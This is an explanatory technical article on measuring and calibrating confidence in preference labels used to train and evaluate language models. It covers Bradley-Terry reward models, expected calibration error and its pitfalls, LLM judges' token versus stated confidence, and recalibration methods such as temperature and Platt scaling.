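# Calibrating confidence in preference labels with ensembles, conformal prediction and bias estimation

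## What does confidence in a preference label mean?

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or model judged better. Developers use these labels to train and compare language models. Many of the labels are mistaken, and many more record one side of a question on which people disagree. Researchers therefore try to estimate the probability that each label is right, which is called its preference confidence. These estimates are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the labels with 80% confidence are right. Checking this requires a definition of "right", which is less obvious for preferences than for, say, weather forecasts.

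### One pair and its label

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates disagreement over length with two language model responses to a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response has 356 words and a numbered list of factors to consider. The other has 53 words and opens by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. The pair comes from MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 pairs with four annotations each. The annotators (people recruited to compare responses) chose the better response or declared a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, a similar collection, three to five annotators gave each response its own score from 1 to 5, and the preference follows from the difference between the scores.

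Most of this detail is usually lost before training. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that the most common practice is to record which response was preferred and discard how strongly. When several people have judged a pair, developers commonly take the majority vote. Four opinions on the necklace question, with their ties and degrees of preference, become one record that labels one response "chosen" and the other "rejected", so a unanimous pair looks the same as one split three to one.

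Preference labels now come from models and programs as well as people. An LLM judge is a language model that is given a prompt and two responses and told to pick the better one. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, and the price of feedback from a model such as GPT-4o at less than a cent. A reward model, which gives each response a numerical score, can also produce labels if the higher-scoring response is treated as the better one. For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the source of the rejected response determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. That response may come from the same model as the chosen one, an earlier version of that model, a generator built to produce bad answers, or a human writer.

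### From labels to probabilities

In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its responses highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in the first step. The reward model is typically a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal representation of the last token (the last word or word fragment) into a single number.

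To get from scores to labels, the reward model needs an assumption about how preferences arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and call their difference the margin, m = r(A) − r(B). The probability that A is preferred to B is then the sigmoid of the margin:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

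A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a margin of 1 gives 0.73 and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(m), where m is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's. The table shows these values for five margins. Its last column is the rate at which the loss falls as the margin grows, which measures how strongly the label influences the model's update.

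| Margin in favour of the chosen response | Probability of the label | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The last column shows much of the reason people worry about wrong labels. Suppose the reward model already ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 2. A correct label on that pair pushes the model with a strength of 0.12, while a reversed label pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.88, about seven times as hard. The loss produces a stronger push when a label contradicts the model's ranking, even if the label is an annotator's mistake.

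Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model but keeps the formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the third step of RLHF, where the language model maximises reward under a penalty of strength β for departing from a reference model. That problem has an exact solution, and they turned it around so that the reward becomes a function of the language model itself:

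r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x under the model in training, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, and Z(x) is a normalising term that takes a great deal of computation. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the margin, which then goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 means that training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 10 more than that of the rejected one. Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the update is larger when the current margin favours the rejected response. A reversed label is therefore as disruptive here as in a reward model.

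A reward model can be very good at picking the better response while its probabilities, σ(m), are far off. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun and Shen, 2024) points out that a reward model only has to get the order of the responses right to do its job. Doubling both scores keeps that order but turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 2, which raises the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. A score also means nothing by itself, because adding 5 to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. σ(m) therefore needs to be tested before it is used as a measure of confidence. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) interprets σ(m) as confidence and then tests it with the expected calibration error, which measures the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

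The formula also requires margins to add. If A beats B by a margin of 1 and B beats C by a margin of 1, then A must beat C by a margin of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Real annotators' preferences may not follow this pattern, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the model as a local approximation to a more complex process. The formula also doesn't specify whose preference the probability describes.

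### Three things "right" can mean

Suppose ten annotators compare the two necklace responses. Six choose the short one and four choose the long one, and the short response is labeled as better in the dataset. How confident should we be in that label?

If a label is right when the next annotator would agree with it, confidence in this label should be about 0.6, provided that the ten annotators are typical of future ones. A method that gave the label a confidence of 0.95 would be overconfident, even if the short response looks sensible.

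If a right label is one with which the majority agrees, and the majority means most of these ten people, the confidence is 1. The votes are in. Some doubt returns if the ten stand for a larger pool, since a pool that leans slightly towards the long response can easily produce six votes for the short one. Treat every possible split of the pool as equally likely beforehand, and Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.73 that most of the pool favours the short response. (That this equals the figure for a margin of 1 is a coincidence.)

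The label could also be right by some external standard, such as an answer key or a program that runs the code in a response. The necklace question hardly has such a standard, but an arithmetic problem does. Suppose one response to the problem is correct and the other is incorrect, and ten annotators without the answer key split six to four. Anyone with the key can put the confidence at 1 or 0. Without it, the confidence depends on how good the annotators are. If each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and both responses were equally likely to be correct before the vote, then four votes on each side cancel and two remain. The odds in favour of the label are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, which makes the confidence 0.84. If the annotators are guessing, it is 0.5. If the wrong answer fools most people, so that each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the confidence is 0.31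 and the label is more likely wrong than right. Independence matters too, because ten people who all favour the longer response whatever it contains provide much less evidence than ten separate judgments.

So a six-to-four label can have a correctly calculated confidence of 0.6, 1 or 0.84, and the right figure depends on the use. A company that wants to know how often a new user will be content with the short response needs the 0.6. Someone who scores an LLM judge against majority labels needs the probability of matching the majority. For medical or mathematical answers, the external standard is usually what matters, and agreement among annotators is only evidence about it. A claim that a judge's confidence is accurate is therefore incomplete without the standard used to decide which label was correct.

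A reward model's training data push it towards one of these meanings, often without anyone choosing it. If the model is trained on all ten votes as separate labels, the loss on this pair is lowest at a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a margin of 0.41. If it is trained only on the majority's verdict, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which pushes the model's confidence towards 1. A real reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once and fits none of them exactly, but the labels still push its confidence in these directions. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the related criticism that a reward model trained on aggregated preferences cannot distinguish pairs on which all annotators agree from pairs on which they split evenly. One remedy is a soft label, which records the share of votes (0.6) instead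 of only the verdict (1). *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds such labels from datasets with several annotations per comparison. Soft labels have the same effect on the loss as the ten separate votes, but they still require paying for all ten.

### Which uncertainty more data removes

The four annotators who chose the long response may have had different reasons. One may have been tired or misread the instructions, while another may have wanted the list of factors it contained. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise, which includes annotators' mistakes, from preference ambiguity, where more than one response is valid because users want different things. It also acknowledges that some tasks have no single correct preference. Zeng and colleagues note that even the answer one person expects to a given question can change with the situation.

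Statisticians make a similar distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which remains because people differ or the comparison is close. The necklace votes involve both kinds. If ninety more people voted and the total came to sixty against forty, the probability that most of the pool favours the short response would rise from 0.73 to about 0.98, because the new votes would remove nearly all the epistemic uncertainty about the majority. The probability that the next annotator agrees would still be 0.6. A thousand more votes would make that estimate more precise but would not move it towards 1.

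A single confidence value mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, describes the standard way to separate them. If the label is coded as 1 or 0, its total variance is the sum of an epistemic part, which is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible models, and an aleatoric part, which is the average variance that remains within each model. If two reward models both give the short necklace response a probability of 0.6, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and all of it is aleatoric because the models agree. If one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.3, the average and the total variance are the same as before, but 0.09 of the variance is epistemic and 0.15 is aleatoric. Anyone who saw only the average would treat the two cases alike, although further labels could reduce the uncertainty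 much more in the second.

This calculation depends on the assumptions of the models used in it. The plain Bradley-Terry model gives each response one fixed true score, so *RewardUQ* assigns all the aleatoric uncertainty to the random draw that produces the label. Other researchers model each score as a normal distribution with its own spread. The wider the spread, the closer the predicted probability moves to 0.5, even when the average scores are far apart. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the two parts from different data, using disagreement among several trained models as the epistemic part and disagreement among several human ratings of the same item as the aleatoric part.

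The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on what "right" means. If it means agreement with a fixed group of ten people, or with an answer key, the right label is a fact that can be found out, and all the uncertainty is epistemic. If it means agreement with the next annotator, some uncertainty will remain however many votes other people cast. Knowing who the next annotator is could remove part of it. A person who always prefers short answers is quite predictable, so what looked like chance in the pool was partly missing information about its members.

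### What one can do with a confidence value

The simplest use of confidence is to decide whether to keep a label. A developer sets a threshold, say 0.8, and trains only on the labels above it. A gentler option is to weight each label by multiplying its term in the loss by a number between 0 and 1. At the same margin, a label with a weight of 0.2 then contributes a fifth as much gradient as one with full weight. Developers can also correct a label, either by reversing it when its confidence falls below 0.5 or by replacing it with a soft label. Or they can send the pair to another annotator or a stronger judge. On Lambert's prices, a human answer costs at least a hundred times as much as a model's, so the choice of which pairs to send to people matters.

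These uses require different properties of the confidence value. Dropping the least reliable tenth of a dataset only requires that confidence rank right labels above wrong ones, a property called discrimination and usually measured by AUROC. A threshold meant to mark labels as "at least 80% likely to be right" requires calibrated values, and so does a soft label. Asking for more opinions is worth the money mainly where the uncertainty is epistemic. For the necklace pair, a hundred more opinions would cost at least a hundred dollars and mostly confirm that people disagree, while dropping the pair would remove the evidence of their disagreement.

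Researchers estimate confidence in preference labels in three main ways. Ensemble methods give the same pair to several models, or to several variants of one model or prompt, and treat the spread of the results as uncertainty. Conformal prediction uses pairs with trusted labels to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit, without assuming any particular distribution of the data. Whoever supplies the trusted labels therefore decides what counts as correct. Bias and noise estimation models sources of labeling error, such as a judge's preference for long responses or an annotator's rate of slips, and adjusts the label or its confidence to compensate.

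## How is the calibration of a preference confidence measured?

Researchers check confidence values in groups, because a single label is either right or wrong and a confidence of 0.7 allows for both. They take pairs whose labels they trust and sort a model's probabilities for those pairs into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7. They then compare the average probability in each bin with the share of its pairs in which the predicted preference matches the trusted label. A reliability diagram plots this share against the average probability, and the model is calibrated if the points lie on the diagonal.

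The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |freq(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total number of predictions, conf(b) is the average predicted probability in the bin, and freq(b) is the share of the bin's predictions that are correct. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to its predictions on 50 pairs and gets 40 right, and assigns 0.6 on 50 other pairs and gets 30 right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, and each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is 0.05.

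### Files that list the winner first

Preference datasets usually store the chosen response first and the rejected one second. Testing the probability the model gives to the chosen response is like checking a rain forecast only on days when it rained, because the label is 1 in every row.

If a reward model gives the winner a probability of 0.7 in 70 pairs and 0.3 in another 30, it picks the right response 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.7 in each pick, so it is perfectly calibrated. But the naive calculation bins these pairs by the winner's probability. The observed share of wins is then 1 in both bins, which leaves a gap of 0.3 in the 0.7 bin and 0.7 in the 0.3 bin. The ECE is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

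Adding each pair a second time in reversed order, with the label 0, fixes this. In the reversed copy, the model's probability for the first response is 1 minus the original value. The bins then fill as follows.

| Stated probability that the first response wins | Wins (original order) | Losses (reversed order) | Observed share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |

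Both gaps are now 0, and so is the ECE.

The naive ECE overstates the error and can also rank an overconfident model above a calibrated one. When every label is 1, the ECE is 1 minus the average probability given to the winner, so it falls whenever that average rises. Suppose a second model gets the same 70 pairs right and the same 30 wrong, but gives the winner a probability of 0.99 where the first gives 0.7, and 0.01 where the first gives 0.3. Its naive ECE is 0.30, lower than the first model's 0.42. With the reversed pairs added, its ECE is 0.29 and the first model's is 0.

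Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) described this problem and proposed the reversed pairs in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They found only one earlier paper that measured the calibration of reward models. That paper took the larger of the two probabilities as the model's confidence and counted how often the model's pick was right, which gives the same overall ECE but fills only the half of the diagram above 0.5. *RewardUQ* (February 2026) also uses the doubled set, both for predictions and for the upper and lower bounds that some reward models put on them. Doubling the set makes the diagram symmetric about its centre. An overconfident model gives a line that is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, while an underconfident model gives an S-shaped curve.

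A reward model scores each response separately, so reversing a pair requires no further scoring. An LLM judge takes both responses in one prompt, and its answer may change with their order, so the reversed pair has to go through the judge again. Adding the reversed pairs does not add evidence, so error bars for a hundred pairs and their reversals should still use a sample size of one hundred.

### Calibrated but uninformative

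A model that answers 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of 0 on the doubled set, since exactly half of the labels are 1. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out that binned measures in general have this problem, because a predictor that always returns the average puts every prediction in one bin and scores perfectly.

The Brier score is harder to satisfy in this way. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0:

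Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better. For a group of predictions that share a stated probability c and come true with frequency f, the score equals (c − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term penalises miscalibration. The second is smallest when f is near 0 or 1, so a model scores better if it separates the cases that come true from those that don't. Park and colleagues note that, because of the second term, even a perfectly calibrated model usually scores above 0.

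AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. Draw one right label and one wrong label at random, and write c_right and c_wrong for their confidence values:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means that every right label has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is the value expected from random confidence. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so it stays the same if they all move closer to 1 and keep the same order.

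The next table shows these measures for four hypothetical judges on 100 pairs. For each pair, a judge picks a winner and assigns a confidence to its pick. The last judge assigns 0.9 to 50 pairs and gets 45 of them right, and it assigns 0.5 to the other 50 and gets 25 right.

| Stated confidence | Picks that are right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every pair | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
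| 0.7 for every pair | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for every pair | 70% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for half, 0.5 for half | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Three of the four judges have an ECE of 0, but only the last one's confidence could help a developer decide which labels to drop. The constant confidence of 0.7 matches that judge's average accuracy but doesn't show which of its labels are likely to be wrong.

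AUROC has a similar ordering problem. When it is calculated on the doubled set, to measure how well the probabilities separate first responses that win from first responses that lose, the constant-0.7 judge gets 0.70 instead of 0.50. That number reflects how often the judge's picks are right. It doesn't measure how well the judge's confidence separates good picks from bad ones, which is what filtering requires.

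### Why noisy labels lowered the calibration error

Shen and colleagues also reversed a random share of the training labels in four preference datasets and trained reward models on them. With 30% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset reversed, the ECE on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Accuracy also fell, but across four base models, those trained on the noisy UltraFeedback labels kept 93% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs. The lowest share kept on any dataset was 79%.

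The explanation lies in what the noise does to the probabilities. If the first response truly wins with probability p, and a share ε of labels is reversed (the flip rate), the recorded label favours that response with probability

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

A model trained on such labels learns q, which is closer to 0.5 than p is. Shen and colleagues observed this compression in every dataset. The compression leaves most pairs on the correct side of 0.5, so accuracy held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong.

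Compression can reduce an overconfident model's ECE. The judge that states 0.99 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0.29. If a flip rate of 0.3 moves its probabilities as the formula predicts, 0.99 becomes 0.696 and the ECE falls to almost 0. The same noise would move the calibrated judge's 0.7 to 0.58 and raise its ECE from 0 to 0.12. At a flip rate of 0.5, the model learns nothing from the labels, so every probability becomes 0.5 and the ECE is 0.

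The noise lowered ECE by offsetting overconfidence that was already there, but it also reduced accuracy somewhat, so the lower ECE is not a reason to prefer noisy data. Temperature scaling can compress the confidences by the same amount without changing any picks, so accuracy stays the same. It divides every margin by a constant fitted on held-out labels. Dividing by 5.4, for example, turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.70. When a dataset or training method is credited with better calibration, the first thing to check is whether accuracy and the Brier score improved too.

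### Measuring against votes

All these calculations assume one correct label per pair. If that label is the majority's choice, ECE penalises a model for confidence that reflects disagreement among annotators. A model that assigns 0.6 to the majority's choice when annotators split six to four counts as underconfident, because its choice always matches the majority label.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed how large this effect can be on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An imaginary classifier that reports the exact vote shares always agrees with the majority, but its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the classifier that matches the votes exactly. Temperature scaling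 reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes only fell from 0.26 to 0.22, and it moved further from the votes on some items where it had been close. ChaosNLI consists of items chosen for disagreement, so the effect would be smaller on a dataset where most votes are lopsided.

Baan and colleagues use a distance that requires no bins. For two responses, it is |p − v| for each pair, where p is the model's probability that the first response is preferred and v is the first response's share of the votes. The distance can also be squared, giving (p − v)². The ordinary Brier score, which scores p against each vote separately, averages to (p − v)² + v(1 − v), and the second term is the same for every model. The two squared scores therefore rank models identically, but only (p − v)² is always 0 when p equals v.

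In the July 2026 preprint *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah fitted the temperature that corrects a model's confidence in two ways, once to hard labels (the majority class for each item) and once to the vote shares. Both versions were then scored against held-out vote shares using the Brier score. The data were ChaosNLI and a set of images with about 51 human labels each. The temperature fitted to hard labels had a worse Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.002 to 0.134. The average difference was 0.003 for images, where people mostly agree, and 0.079 for text. The temperature fitted to hard labels was also always too low, by a factor of 1.26 to 3.48, which left the models too confident.

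The two targets conflict in one of Dogah's models, the small language model DistilBERT. Switching it to the temperature fitted to votes improved its Brier score against the votes from 0.184 to 0.140 but worsened its ECE against the majority from 0.091 to 0.130. This evidence is limited because the largest language model has 340 million parameters, and the biggest shortfalls come from a part of ChaosNLI where the models were right only 50–53% of the time. These are also classification tasks, so they are only an analogy for preferences. But the same reasoning applies, since a majority label hides a six-to-four split whether people are judging images or responses.

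For preferences, *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the squared distance between a judge's stated probability and the vote share, alongside ECE and the Brier score. These measures can rank methods differently. For a judge built on Gemma-2-9B, temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than the best of the paper's own training methods (0.083 against 0.088), but the paper's method had a smaller squared distance to the vote share (0.076 against 0.084). The votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which answered ten times per pair under randomly chosen personas, so the test measures how well a judge imitates another model's spread of answers. Ten votes also give only a rough estimate of the true share. If the true share is 0.6, a judge that states exactly 0.6 will still have an expected squared distance of 0.024 from the share among ten votes.

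*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) applies the vote-share target to a set of reward functions, whose combined preference on each pair should match the split among annotators. It proves that the set can be small, with on the order of 1/ε functions being enough to keep the expected calibration error below ε.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) criticises Baan and colleagues for treating the vote share as the correct confidence by definition. If judges make independent mistakes and each is right more often than not, the majority's chance of being right is higher than its vote share, and the difference grows as judges are added. This objection is sound for questions with an answer key, such as the earlier arithmetic problem, but the vote share is the better target for the necklace question. A preference dataset usually contains both kinds of pair, so a single calibration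 score is hard to interpret unless the dataset's owner separates them.

### What the bins hide

ECE also depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a wide bin. Suppose a judge assigns a confidence of 0.62 to pairs it labels correctly 78% of the time, and 0.78 to an equal number of pairs it labels correctly 62% of the time. In a bin from 0.6 to 0.8, the average confidence and the share of correct labels are both 0.70, so the gap is 0 although every confidence is off by 0.16. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that using too few bins, even the customary 15, led to underestimates of ECE in some of its experiments.

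Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because a bin with few pairs can show a gap by chance. If a perfectly calibrated judge states 0.7 for every pair in a bin, the expected gap is about 0.11 with ten pairs and about 0.01 with a thousand. Adding reversed pairs doesn't help, since each mirrored bin repeats the same chance error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that minimises the bias grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived an optimal number of bins from theoretical bounds, both for equal-width bins and for bins with equal numbers of predictions. An ECE of 0.05 from a few hundred pairs may therefore be mostly noise, and two papers' values are comparable only if their bins and sample sizes are similar.

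Reversed pairs can hide miscalibration when the number of bins is odd. With 15 equal bins, the middle one runs from about 0.47 to 0.53, and a pair that falls in it in one order also falls in it in the other. Each such pair contributes one win, one loss and two probabilities that add up to 1, so the gap between accuracy and confidence in that bin is always 0. A model could assign a probability of 0.52 to choices that are right 90% of the time, and the bin would add nothing to the measured calibration error. An even number of bins avoids this by putting a boundary at 0.5.

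*V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a classifier that learns how outcomes depend on the stated probabilities. The estimate is exact as long as the classifier correctly identifies whether the true frequency is above or below each stated probability. The effect of a mistake is proportional to the gap between the two, so mistakes where the model is nearly calibrated change the estimate little.

Errors can cancel among cases with the same stated probability, and neither finer bins nor a better estimator will reveal them. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two kinds of weather forecast that both put the chance of rain at 0.3. If it rains after 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, the pooled forecasts can look perfectly calibrated. Similarly, a judge could state 0.7 for every pair but be right on 90% of coding questions and 50% of requests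 for advice. A developer who trusted the 0.7 and kept the judge's labels on advice would be keeping labels no better than chance. Measuring calibration separately for each type of prompt would reveal these errors, but each type would then need enough trusted labels to fill its own bins.

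## How well calibrated are reward models and LLM judges to begin with?

An LLM judge can supply a confidence in two ways without further training. The first is the probability of its answer token. A judge told to reply "A" or "B" assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers rescale the probabilities of the two letters to add up to 1. If "A" has 0.72 and "B" has 0.08, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. The second is stated confidence, a number the judge writes when the prompt asks how sure it is. The judge generates this number as text, so it need not match the token probability.

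### How judges score on both measures

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested both kinds of confidence on chatbot answers from the AlpacaEval benchmark and summaries from the TL;DR dataset. They left out ties and counted a judge as right when it agreed with the majority of human annotators. Both measures were consistently overconfident, although earlier studies had found them reliable on tasks with few possible answers. GPT-4-turbo matched the majority on 72% of the AlpacaEval pairs and had an ECE of about 0.22 with either measure. If all of that error was overconfidence, the judge's average confidence was about 0.94.

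Mistral-7B did much worse. It was right on 62% of the pairs, so reporting 100% confidence every time would have given it an ECE of 0.38. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.41, so it was also underconfident on some pairs. Jung and colleagues responded with an ensemble of simulated annotators, which the next section covers.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) repeated the comparison with four newer judges, though these also date from 2024. It used 2,000 pairs without ties from each of MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. The table shows Jung and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval and *SCOPE*'s results on MT-Bench.

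| Judge | Benchmark | Picks that are right | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | AlpacaEval | 72.4% | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.642 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | AlpacaEval | 64.4% | 0.293 | 0.306 | 0.581 | 0.505 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 61.8% | 0.374 | 0.414 | 0.457 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 73.1% | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.658 | 0.497 |
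| Qwen2.5-14B | MT-Bench | 75.2% | 0.234 | 0.114 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MT-Bench | 78.3% | 0.198 | 0.189 | 0.706 | 0.457 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 75.5% | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.741 | 0.484 |

In the newer tests, stated confidence had a lower ECE than token probability in ten of the twelve combinations of judge and benchmark. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench, where stated confidence had twice the ECE, and Qwen2.5-32B on Chatbot Arena, where the two were equal. But the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.45 and 0.50 in all twelve, no better than chance, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 for token probability.

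### Which confidence helps with choosing labels

Llama-3.1-70B's stated confidence scores much like a constant. If the judge had stated 85% confidence for every MT-Bench pair, its ECE would have been 0.095 and its AUROC 0.5, almost exactly what Badshah and colleagues measured. A constant can have a low ECE but is useless for filtering. A developer who dropped the half of the labels with the lowest stated confidence would be left with about the same error rate.

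Token probability does help identify wrong labels. Badshah and colleagues also tried keeping only labels with a token probability of at least 0.9. For Llama-3.1-70B on MT-Bench, this kept 81% of the labels and reduced the error rate from 24.5% to 18.4%. It follows that about half of the rejected labels were wrong, which is no better than chance. However, if the token probabilities had been well calibrated, at most about 10% of the remaining labels would have been wrong.

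Some of these faults are easier to fix than others. With some trusted labels, a developer can learn that this judge is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, and rescale the confidence to match. If a judge's stated confidence is unrelated to its errors, rescaling can bring the ECE close to 0 but won't make the confidence any better at finding those errors. Token probability is therefore the better starting point for filtering, even where its ECE is higher. Averaging token probability over both response orders, which a later section explains, lowered its ECE in all twelve combinations.

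Some commercial providers don't return token probabilities, which leaves stated confidence as the cheap option. It can be somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-3.5-turbo on the TL;DR summaries but only 0.55 for GPT-4-turbo. A developer who has to rely on it should first measure its AUROC on trusted labels.

### Reward models

A reward model that outputs only a score has one raw measure of confidence, σ(m). Zeng and colleagues found that ordinary training tends to produce extreme scores, which they call over-rewarding. They treat each score as the sum of a part that reflects preferences shared across datasets and a "drift" specific to one dataset. The training loss depends only on the total margin, so it falls when either part grows. If one dataset's annotators like long answers, the model can reduce its loss by giving long answers ever higher scores, which also raises its confidence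 on pairs from other datasets. To limit this, Zeng and colleagues mix several datasets in each training batch and weight them so that the drift grows as little as possible.

Thies and colleagues measured calibration on RewardBench2, where each prompt has four candidate responses and the reward model has to identify the best. They converted the scores to probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses:

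P(response i is best) = e^(r_i) / Σ_j e^(r_j)

For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The ECE then compares these probabilities with how often the responses are actually best.

Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, although the calibration and accuracy rankings did not match perfectly. The relation was strongest for safety prompts and for prompts that test whether a model notices off-topic answers. It was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with precise, checkable constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a weaker guide to correctness in mathematics because one small slip can make an answer completely wrong.

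Part of this correlation follows from how ECE is calculated. Suppose two reward models give their top choice a probability of 0.95 on every prompt, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35, even though neither model's confidence distinguishes easy prompts from hard ones. A good score on this test also doesn't guarantee calibrated preference labels. In one example from Thies and colleagues, a model gives each of three responses the correct one-in-three chance of being best, but puts the chance that the first beats the second at 2/3 when it is really 1/2.

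*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds uncertainty into the reward model by replacing the single score with a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The distribution comes from the probabilities of the nine digit tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. The probability that response A beats response B is then the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

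P(A beats B) = Σ_s p_A(s) × P(B's rating < s)

If A is equally likely to be rated 5 or 7, and B is equally likely to be rated 4 or 6, A wins with probability 0.75. Equal ratings count for neither response, so P(A beats B) and P(B beats A) usually sum to less than 1 and need rescaling before being used as preference confidences.

Training maximises this probability for the chosen response. A variant also uses labels of bad, normal or good for each response, and pushes the ratings towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. On RewardBench, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an ECE of 26.7% before training, 10.6% after ordinary training and 5.2% after training with the quality labels.

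This improvement has limited relevance to preference labels because the ECE was calculated after grouping the ratings into the same three tiers. It therefore measures calibration on how good a response is, not on which of two responses is better. Accuracy in this test rose from 69.6% to 90.9%, but accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary pairs fell from 91.3% to 88.9% when the quality labels were added. The drop in ECE may also come mostly from the model being right more often, rather than from more cautious confidence. If all the measured error was overconfidence, average confidence was about 96% both before training and at the end.

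### Recalibration with held-out labels

A developer can correct raw confidence after training without changing the model. They collect pairs with trusted labels that were held out from training, compute the margin for each pair, and fit a curve that turns margins into probabilities. For a judge's token probability p, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), replace the margin, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to a margin of about 2.2. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression fit different kinds of curves.

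Temperature scaling uses σ(m/T). The developer chooses the constant T that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on the held-out labels, and an overconfident model gets a T above 1.

Platt scaling adds a second constant, b, and uses σ(am + b). If a judge tends to favour whichever response comes first, and m is positive when it prefers the first response, a negative b offsets that tendency on average. A reward model has no such tendency, so when the held-out set contains every pair in both orders, its best b is 0 and Platt scaling becomes temperature scaling.

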